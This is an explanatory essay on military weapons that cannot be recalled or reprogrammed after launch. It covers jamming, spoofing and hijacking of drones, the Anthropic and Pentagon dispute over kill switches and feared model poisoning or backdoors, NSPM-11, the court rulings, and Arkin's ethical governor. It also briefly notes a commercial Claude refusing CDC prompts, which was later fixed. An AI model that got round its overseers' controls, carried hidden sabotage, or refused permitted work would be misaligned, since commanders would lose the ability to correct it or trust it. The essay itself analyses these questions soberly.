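# Military robots that cannot be overridden or reprogrammed: the reasons for such designs and their effect on recall and accountability

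## What can be commanded after launch, and by whom

Most armed drones take orders by radio throughout their flight. In a no-remote-override design, the weapon accepts no orders after launch, so nobody, including its operator, can change its behaviour from a distance. An unalterable directive is an instruction fixed inside a weapon so that the people who use it cannot change it, even if the weapon still takes other orders by radio. Both names are descriptive labels, not terms of military doctrine, though weapons already in service have some of the features. Designers usually close the radio channel for security, since an enemy may find a way into anything the operator can reach. Fixing an instruction more often reflects distrust of whoever might later want to change it. Both designs take away someone's power to correct the weapon, and if it then does harm, it may be difficult to settle who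 is responsible.

Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found behind enemy lines twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drone arrives, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. (The scattering tanks come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), which considers whether a swarm may then hunt them one by one.) One tank has stopped in a farmyard with a family in the house. The operator sees this on the drone's video and wants to call off the attack or send the drone after a different tank. The order has to travel by radio, and the enemy also has transmitters within range of the drone's receiver, so it may try to jam the order or send a forged one. A drone with no receiver would prevent both, but the operator would then be unable to stop the attack on the farmyard.

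In 2017 the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* described how several major military powers were developing stealth combat drones that would have to work deep behind enemy lines with little or no contact with their controllers.

### Four powers and the people who may hold them

An override is any order given after launch that replaces what the weapon would otherwise do. An order to stop, or recall, a weapon ends its mission before the attack by making it return, break off or destroy itself. An order to redirect it sends it to another place, and an order to change its target gives it another object to hit. An order to reprogram it alters the software it uses to fly and recognise targets.

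The Harop, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, illustrates the first three. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target and explodes into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 such weapons from ten countries. On Bode and Watts's reading of the maker's description, the Harop's operator chooses the holding area before launch, can change the flight path afterwards, inspects the target on video before authorising the strike, and can still abort if the situation on the ground changes. The same aircraft can then attack again. Operators of the American Switchblade 600 can also abort at any time and then engage the same target or others, according to *Switchblade® 600*, the product page of its maker, AeroVironment. The naval magazine Seapower gives the example of an operator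 who aborts after spotting non-combatants too close to the target.

Crews normally reprogram military robots on the ground between missions, although they could in principle send new software by radio.

The distinction between the four commands matters because the wrong person could do more harm with some than with others. An enemy who could only stop the drone over the farmyard would deprive the brigade of one drone. An enemy who could change its target might send it back to attack the brigade. Reprogramming could be worse still, since one corrupted update may reach every weapon that accepts it.

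The operator is the clearest example of someone who holds these powers. Operators usually work from a ground control station, often just a rugged laptop or tablet, which shows the weapon's position, height, speed and sensor images. Higher command mostly acts through the operator, so a general who wants to cancel a strike tells the operator to cancel it. A design that takes a power from the operator therefore generally takes it from everyone above the operator too, unless headquarters has its own channel to the weapon.

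The manufacturer influences the weapon mainly before launch, by writing its software and issuing updates. It may also have views on how its product is used. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. An insider with legitimate access to the weapon, the control station or the codes may use that access for his own purposes. An enemy can also corrupt a supplier, which threatens even a weapon without a receiver. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of weapon failure, alongside jamming, spoofing and cyber-attack.

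### The command link and interference with it

The command link is the channel through which a weapon receives orders after launch. It is usually a radio link, and often sends pictures back as well. Some small munitions, including the Switchblade and the Turkish Kargu-2, use a line-of-sight link between the control station and the aircraft, so a hill may block it even without enemy interference.

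Jamming blocks a signal so that no order reaches the weapon. Spoofing sends a false signal that the weapon accepts as real. In hijacking, an attacker takes over the link or the software and controls the weapon. A jammed weapon can't receive orders from anyone, and the operator will probably notice the loss of contact, but a hijacked one may still appear normal on the operator's screen.

Many drones rely on satellite navigation as well as a command link, and Bode and Watts note that an enemy can jam or spoof the navigation signal too. The defence publisher Janes lists an encrypted data link for orders and a separate anti-spoofing module for navigation on the Switchblade 600. Removing a weapon's command receiver does not stop a false navigation signal from sending it to the wrong place. Some makers advertise munitions that work without satellite navigation. One way to do this is to have the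 operator steer by the onboard camera, but the weapon then depends more heavily on its command link.

The designer has to choose a link-loss default, which is what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It might fly home, circle, crash itself somewhere harmless, or continue its mission. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected after the data connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. If the default is to continue, a weapon with a command link behaves like one without a link while the jamming lasts, and the operator cannot use any of the powers they formally hold over it.

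### Who picks the target

How much of the targeting the machine does itself is a separate question. The usual terms for describing this come from Department of Defense definitions dated January 2023. Those definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes that memorandum as its starting point.

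A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is operator-supervised if its operators can intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and people tend to call it "fully autonomous" if nobody can. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three types to the popular phrases human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". It adds that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, which is one reason treaty negotiators have relied on the equally disputed standard of meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep real, informed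 control over the use of force.

Some real weapons are hard to place in these categories. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and they can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a human still makes the final call on each target, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked retreating forces there without any data connection. The manufacturer disputes this. The Russian V2U, first seen in February 2025, is perhaps the clearest recent candidate for full autonomy, but the description comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

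These categories depend mainly on who selects the target and only partly on who can intervene later, though people often confuse the two. A machine that chooses its own targets may still obey an order to stop. A missile may be impossible to control after launch even though its crew chose the target, so the label "semi-autonomous" does not guarantee that a weapon can be recalled.

### Two meanings of "unalterable directive"

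An unalterable directive can be either of two things, and arguments for one are not arguments for the other.

A fixed mission order is a task set before launch that nobody can change afterwards, such as attacking radars of a certain type inside a certain area. The commander can still choose the task freely before launch and can give the next weapon a different order. A weapon with a fixed mission order can also carry a stop-only channel, a command link that can end the mission but cannot redirect or reprogram the weapon.

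A fixed rule of conduct is a built-in prohibition that commanders cannot remove, such as never attacking a marked hospital. It applies on every mission, during both planning and flight, but it need not restrict the command link. A remotely piloted drone with such a rule would still turn back, change course or switch targets whenever its operator told it to, and would refuse only an order to attack the hospital. In the farmyard case, the fixed mission order prevents a correction, whereas a fixed rule might have prevented the attack, provided that the rule covered farmhouses and the machine could recognise one.

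"Unalterable" here means that the weapon's users cannot change its rules. A manufacturer or ministry that can still rewrite them has gained the power that commanders lost.

### From full remote control to no receiver

The table below lists the designs from most open to most closed. "Operator" includes higher command acting through the operator. The last column lists only the openings that result from the design itself.

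| Design and example | Stop | Redirect | Change target | Reprogram in flight | Openings for an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote control: remotely piloted armed drones | Operator | Operator | Operator | Manufacturer or maintainer, if the link carries software | Jam the link, or hijack it and gain every power it carries |
| Loitering munition with an abort function: Harop, Switchblade 600 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Normally nobody | Jam or hijack the link |
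| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon: Altius as Anduril markets it | Operator | Depends on the design | Machine chooses, operator can intervene | Normally nobody | Jam the operator's veto, or forge whatever orders the link accepts |
| Stop-only channel: a design on paper, close to the least that the US definition of "operator-supervised" requires | Operator | Nobody | Nobody outside the weapon | Nobody | Block the stop order, or forge one and waste the weapon |
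| No receiver for orders, machine picks the target: Harpy as first built | Nobody | Nobody | Machine, within limits set before launch | Nobody | Switch off the radar it hunts, or interfere with its navigation |
| No receiver for orders, human picks the target: homing torpedoes, many fire-and-forget missiles | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Decoys |

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defences. It flies to an area chosen by its users and searches for radar signals in frequency bands they specified beforehand. If it finds a match, it can dive on the emitter without supervision. According to Bode and Watts, its maker worked on a data link for remote target designation only in the early 2000s, so the original version seems to have flown without one. They also caution that nobody can verify from public sources when, or whether, its users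 have run it in autonomous mode. The Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling if the radar crew switch off their set, so the people under attack had a crude means of stopping the weapon that the people who launched it apparently lacked.

The weapons at the bottom of the table are not new. Since the Second World War, armed forces have used homing torpedoes and missiles that, in the World Economic Forum article's words, "cannot be recalled once launched". The Department of Defense classes such fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The crew controls the weapon by choosing where to aim and when to fire. This works tolerably well when the flight is short and the seeker covers only a small patch of sea or ground, because little can change between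 launch and impact.

The newer weapons weaken each part of that arrangement. Rafael's small Spike Firefly loiters for about fifteen minutes, and Israel Aerospace Industries gives the Harpy's endurance as nine hours. Bode and Watts report a general trend towards longer flights, wider areas and more kinds of object that the machine may attack. Operators launch many loitering munitions without knowing where or when the strike will happen. A torpedo crew chooses which ship to sink before launch, whereas a Harpy crew decides only that some radar in the area should be destroyed. The particular radar is selected after launch, and without a receiver on the weapon, only the machine can select it.

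## The security case for weapons that take no orders after launch

An operator can call a drone off a farmyard only if the drone has a receiver that acts on stop orders. The crew of a tank under attack would want to send the drone the same order. David Danks, then a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point in *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment. He argued that if a weapon has an off button that works for its owner, "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves".

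Danks reasons from the enemy's incentives, so his argument doesn't depend on a known flaw in any particular weapon. A forged stop order costs far less than an interceptor missile, and if it works once it may work on the next drone too. An enemy therefore has good reason to spend years looking for a way to forge one. Better computer security makes the search harder, but Danks thinks there will almost certainly be some way to trick systems this complex. He hopes at most to make the trick not worth the enemy's effort. He also counts people among the weak points, since an attacker can manipulate the humans around a system into damaging it. The person holding the off button is an obvious target, because an enemy who persuades the operator that a tank is an ambulance can stop the attack without forging an order.

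He wants a human to make a go/no-go decision before the mission begins, and he accepts that nobody may be able to recall the weapon afterwards. He does not claim that every weapon should fly without a receiver. He mentions that loitering weapons have "all kinds of implications", because they can stay in the air for so long after that decision.

The security case for leaving out a command receiver is strongest where the enemy jams heavily. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator would want to stop twenty missions out of a thousand. If nine in ten orders get through, the operator can stop eighteen of the twenty. If jamming cuts that to one in ten, the operator can stop only two. The risk of a forged order may not fall in proportion, because the enemy chooses when to jam and can pause to send one. The receiver may therefore be least useful to its owner where the enemy is trying hardest to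 exploit it.

Whether that justifies removing the receiver depends on what a forged order could do. If the channel carried only stop orders, a forgery would make the brigade lose drones and perhaps let some tanks escape. The brigade would have to lose many drones before the loss outweighed one attack on a family that the operator could have prevented. The balance is different for a weapon that protects people, such as a missile interceptor, because a forged stop order would let the incoming missiles through. Danks discusses only an off button, however. A designer worried about more dangerous orders, such as those that redirect the weapon or change its target, could remove those and keep the off button. The argument also assumes that the weapon cannot reliably tell its owner's order from a forgery, which is as much a question of cryptography as of strategy.

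### One flaw in every weapon

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worries more about scale. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that weapons of the same type may share a fault and so fail together in large numbers. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* raises a similar worry about hacking. It argues that a cyber-attack might ground a modern fighter, but that an attacker would find it very hard to take control of the aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to notice a problem or resist.

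According to that article, greater autonomy makes the attacker's job easier. Someone stealing a remotely piloted drone has to reproduce the pilot's controls and then fly it. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker only has to change the high-level instruction, and the weapon then carries it out. For instance, an enemy who managed to move the hunting area of a radar-seeking munition would not need to know how to fly it.

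The fleet argument is about correlated losses. Suppose an army has a hundred drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost to the enemy. The army should expect to lose one, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose that all hundred run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy finds a flaw that works on every one. The army still loses one drone on average, but it loses none in ninety-nine wars out of a hundred and all of them in the remaining one. If the enemy can also turn the drones against the army, that loss may be unrecoverable. Commanders therefore have good reason to accept serious drawbacks to avoid it, including losing a few more drones in ordinary use.

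If a fleet's weapons have no receivers, nobody can take them over by radio during flight. A cautious planner might choose this design and accept some mistaken attacks, which would mostly happen one at a time, to rule out a radio takeover of the whole fleet.

Scharre's premise does not settle whether weapons should stop taking orders after launch, though, and Defense One's article favours designs that keep people involved in decisions to use force. It compares the problem with the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading algorithms took almost 10 per cent off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge, and the article proposes that humans serve as the circuit breakers for weapons. It acknowledges that a software kill switch only helps while the link works and the weapon still responds.

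Flaws shared across a fleet are also an incomplete argument for closing the command link. A corrupted update or component can introduce such a flaw before launch, and without a receiver the owner has no way to stop the weapons. Closing the link protects a fleet against attacks that arrive by radio during flight, so its value depends on how likely those are compared with other attacks.

### What enemies have managed so far

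There is less public evidence of interference with military drones than the argument might suggest. In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. They could do this because the drones were transmitting at least some of their video unencrypted. US forces had found recordings of the video on captured laptops. American officials said at the time that they had no evidence of anyone taking control of a drone.

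The case most often cited as a hijacking is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, in December 2011. Iran certainly had the drone, since it showed the aircraft on television, apparently in fairly good condition, and President Obama asked for it back. The two governments dispute how Iran got it. Iranian officials claimed that their forces had brought it down electronically, and an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had cut its communications and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question, and both had reasons to prefer their own version.

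A demonstration the following June showed that part of the Iranian story was at least possible. Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the satellite navigation of a small uncrewed helicopter at the White Sands range in New Mexico, with US government observers present. The false signals gave the autopilot the wrong height, and the helicopter began to drop towards the ground until a safety pilot took manual control. The helicopter relied on unencrypted civilian GPS signals, so the test provides little evidence about whether spoofing would work on an aircraft that uses the protected military signal or checks its position by other means.

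None of these incidents shows an enemy sending orders to an armed drone through its command link. The militants in Iraq intercepted the video coming back, and in the other two cases the real or alleged attack targeted navigation, which closing the command link does not protect. In Humphreys's test, a human override saved the aircraft. By the Iranian engineer's account, the American crew's loss of contact also contributed to the capture, because the drone switched to an automatic return that the false signals could exploit.

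There is better evidence of hijacking for cheap commercial drones. Several companies sell counter-drone equipment that takes over the radio link of certain models and lands them, which proves that the threat is real for poorly protected links. For well-protected military links, the case rests mostly on what an enemy might be able to do. Some successful attacks may be secret, since neither the attacker nor the victim gains much by announcing them, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that these links are safe. It is even weaker evidence that a fleet-wide takeover is unlikely to succeed, because nobody would expect to see one often and an enemy would probably save it for a major war.

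### Jamming in Ukraine

Blocking a signal is much easier than imitating one, and both sides in Ukraine jam each other's signals constantly. Much of the fighting involves small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. The radio link is often weakest near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and approaches the target's own jammer. A drone may cross ten kilometres of front and then lose contact with its pilot a few hundred metres from a tank.

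Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the skill of the pilots. This figure includes all failures, such as those caused by jamming or faulty parts, so it is an upper limit on losses to jamming.

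One response has been onboard terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target, and software on the drone keeps it in view and steers into it, even if the pilot's picture disappears. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), estimated that this raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent of attempts to about 70–80 per cent, which would mean between three and a half and eight times as many hits per drone.

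The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting success rate, however, and other observers give a higher one. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20 to 40 per cent of drones got through. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who flew such drones in Ukraine, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be somewhat less than double that. These figures come from different units and counting methods, and none is from a controlled comparison of the same drone with and without the software. Terminal guidance seems to help a good deal under jamming, but the eightfold figure deserves some caution.

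Operators give up much less control with this kind of guidance than with a Harpy. The pilot still chooses the individual target, usually after watching it on video moments before, and loses the ability to recall the drone only if the link fails after that. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in eighteen seconds. A family could still walk out of the farmhouse in that time, but far less can change than during an hour's search by a weapon that chooses among whatever it finds.

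Fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming while still letting the pilot turn it away just before impact. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries pictures to the pilot and orders to the drone. Russian units began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. Because the link uses no radio, an enemy can't jam it from across the field or use its transmissions to locate the pilot. It also answers Danks's worry reasonably well, since an enemy would need to reach the cable or the control station to press the off button.

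A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can resist jamming and still obey its operator. Advocates of closed designs sometimes overlook this option when they argue that a weapon must do without its operator because the enemy will jam the link. The fibre does have drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could have been used for explosives, the cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, commonly to between ten and twenty kilometres in the early versions. That is enough to attack a trench from the next village, but not for a munition that circles for nine hours far behind enemy lines or for the stealth aircraft that armed forces want to send deep into defended airspace. Underwater weapons face a similar difficulty even without an enemy, because radio travels badly through water. The security case for a weapon without a receiver is therefore considerably stronger at long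 range than for most of the drones now flying in Ukraine.

### The supplier as a threat

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy treats the supply chain as something an enemy might infiltrate. In 2026 the American government began to treat a supplier, Anthropic, as a party that might itself interfere. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's AI model Claude through its contractors. Claude is a general-purpose large language model that works mainly with text and can also carry out tasks with software tools, so the dispute concerned much more than weapons. But it raised the same worry that someone outside the chain of command could switch off a military system.

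The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, came to disagree over limits on the use of Claude. The department had used Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said it kept the restriction on weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

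At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

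The two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about any weapon the Pentagon said it wanted. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its security reasoning in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He also feared hidden biases and back doors, and thought the model might get worse as the company introduced new data. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude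 before or during an operation. If Anthropic did have that power, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on the model.

Anthropic answered that it had no such power. According to a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, the company supplies the model to the department or a contractor and cannot access, change or shut down the model after deployment. Anthropic also cannot see what the department's users type. The deployed model does not change by itself, and an "update" means training a new model as a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the department test the replacement before anyone approves it for operational use. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitoring cannot intervene.

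The government offered the court no evidence against this account. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael dropped the claim about shutting the model off and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They feared instead that Anthropic might deliberately "poison" a future version before handing it over.

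That is a more plausible worry than the original one, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure how it will behave in every situation, and tests can miss what a skilled saboteur has hidden. But the worry applies to every company that supplies such a model. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, so its remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic in particular. The judge, Rita Lin, found nothing to support the inference that a company that argued openly about contract terms would secretly sabotage its product. She also noted that the department had not explained why its own tests would miss the problem.

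Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. Judge Lin found no evidence of restrictions beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to calling a company during an attack, whether or not the company could technically enforce its answer. Another of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The executive had raised it with a software vendor, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

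### A switch for the government only

On 5 June 2026, the White House turned the worry about suppliers into a general rule in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not name Anthropic. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the central demand as no "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the last resort.

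There is a good security argument for this rule even if the supplier is trustworthy. If a company can switch off a weapon from its headquarters, an enemy who breaks into the company or bribes one of its engineers may be able to do the same. Danks's off button would then exist in at least two places, and the army would control the security of only one. The memorandum lets agencies carry out the rule through "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause that forbids a company to use its switch leaves the switch in place, where an intruder could still use it. A design that gives the company no access would protect against both the company and an enemy acting through it.

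The approval requirement is slightly ambiguous too. The memorandum's text could be read as applying it only to modifications, which would forbid a supplier from holding any power to disable a system, even with permission. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies it to disabling and degrading as well. Under that reading, a supplier could keep the power to disable a system as long as the government approved each use.

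Under either reading, the government keeps the switch. The same paragraph of the memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum later defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone without a receiver would easily meet the ban on outside interference, but it is hard to see how anyone could monitor or correct it after launch. NSPM-11 therefore points towards a weapon that its chain of command can override but its maker and enemies cannot. No-remote-override designs address the same fear of interference by shutting out everyone, including the owner. The weapon NSPM-11 points towards would instead need a channel that the owner can use and an adversary cannot, which Danks doubts is possible.

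### What the courts decided

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In the first, Judge Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier's public position on its contract. She also held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which took the Pentagon's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor essential to a mission "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

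The Pentagon won the second case on 25 September, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the two-to-one decision. The statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude with restrictions that kept it from performing certain tasks. The company's motive did not matter under this wording. The majority accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but said the statute she applied was narrower. It also found that Hegseth could cut ties with the company completely instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude.

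On 8 April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed that refusal and said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Judge Lin's court had issued a preliminary order in Anthropic's favour in March, so in the meantime the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. After the September ruling, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive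 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

If the ruling stands, its reasoning could apply widely. The National Law Review points out that a developer who can push out software updates might count as a risk, because an update could "manipulate" the product, and so might a provider who can cut off a customer for not paying. Many makers of modern weapons supply updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation, like the words around it. She warned that the government could otherwise blacklist any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

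The appeals court based its decision on what Anthropic had trained into Claude before delivery, so it did not need to find that the company could switch the model off during an operation. This is in some tension with Judge Lin's finding that the ban on lethal autonomous warfare was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The two can be partly reconciled, because training may lead a model to refuse some requests whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Unlike a kill switch, a trained refusal takes effect without a signal, so closing the command link would not remove it. If the customer cannot train it out, it works much like a fixed rule of conduct,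 which some people want in weapons precisely because a commander cannot lift it.

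## The case for rules that no commander can change

People who want fixed rules of conduct in weapons worry that a commander may be mistaken about a target or willing to commit a crime. Closing the command link wouldn't prevent this, since he can give the bad order before launch. A fixed rule could block that order, and it could also stop an enemy from using a hijacked drone to attack its owner's field hospital.

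Some evidence for distrusting people comes from soldiers themselves. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) cites a US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. But most of these troops dealt with civilians face to face, so the survey is weak evidence about people who choose targets for drones.

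For them, honest mistakes probably matter more. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held site about 400 metres away. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list. If someone had loaded the list into a weapon that checked every target against it, the weapon would not have fired.

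The machine can also be wrong. Suppose a commander orders a drone to strike a building, but its software classifies the building as a hospital because there is a red cross on the roof. The enemy has in fact installed artillery there and painted the cross to protect the guns. The painted cross gives the guns no legal protection, and the enemy broke the laws of war by painting it. If the commander knows all this from a reliable source and no civilians are nearby, his order is lawful. Whether the drone obeys depends on the kind of rule it follows and on who can override that rule.

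### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system of this kind in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it examines every lethal action before the robot can take it.

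When the robot's main controller proposes an attack, the governor collects what the sensors and mission data indicate about the target and turns it into simple statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". The governor accepts an identification only if the sensors' measure of certainty passes a threshold chosen before the mission.

The governor then checks the statements against its prohibitions. A long-term store holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and a short-term store holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none does, it checks for an obligation, an instruction to attack a certain kind of target, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot leaves a lawful target alone unless at least one obligation applies.

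If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It compares the expected harm with the target's military importance, which is rated from one to five. In the prototype, an importance of two justified only low collateral damage, and an importance of five justified any amount. The governor allows the attack if it finds an acceptable combination and blocks it otherwise.

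The whole test fits on one line:

Release ⇔ I ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

Here, I means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition that would apply to the attack, each O is an obligation that would require it, and P means that the governor has found a proportionate way to carry it out. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Throughout, the robot must also have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and a human must have assumed responsibility. When the test fails, the robot normally returns to its mission, and the governor shows the operator which rule blocked the attack.

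Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. So even a working governor would permit some civilian deaths, as the laws of war do.

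These tests show that the logic runs as its designers intended. They provide no evidence that a real drone could recognise a hospital, because the team assumed accurate identification. The team also used invented figures for the weapons' effects. Arkin did not claim otherwise, and Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes him describing an earlier report on the design as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

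### The override and its record

In the case of the false hospital, the governor would block the strike and report the prohibition on attacking hospitals, but the commander could overrule it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that his design included two overrides. One works "like a big red button" and stops an attack that the governor would allow. The other forces through an attack that the governor has blocked, but only after the robot has reported why it will not engage and two people have then signed off.

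The overrides belong to a second component, the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that makes a person explicitly accept responsibility before the mission starts. An override also creates a record that named people went ahead after a specific warning, which would make it much harder for them to plead ignorance if the building turned out to be a hospital.

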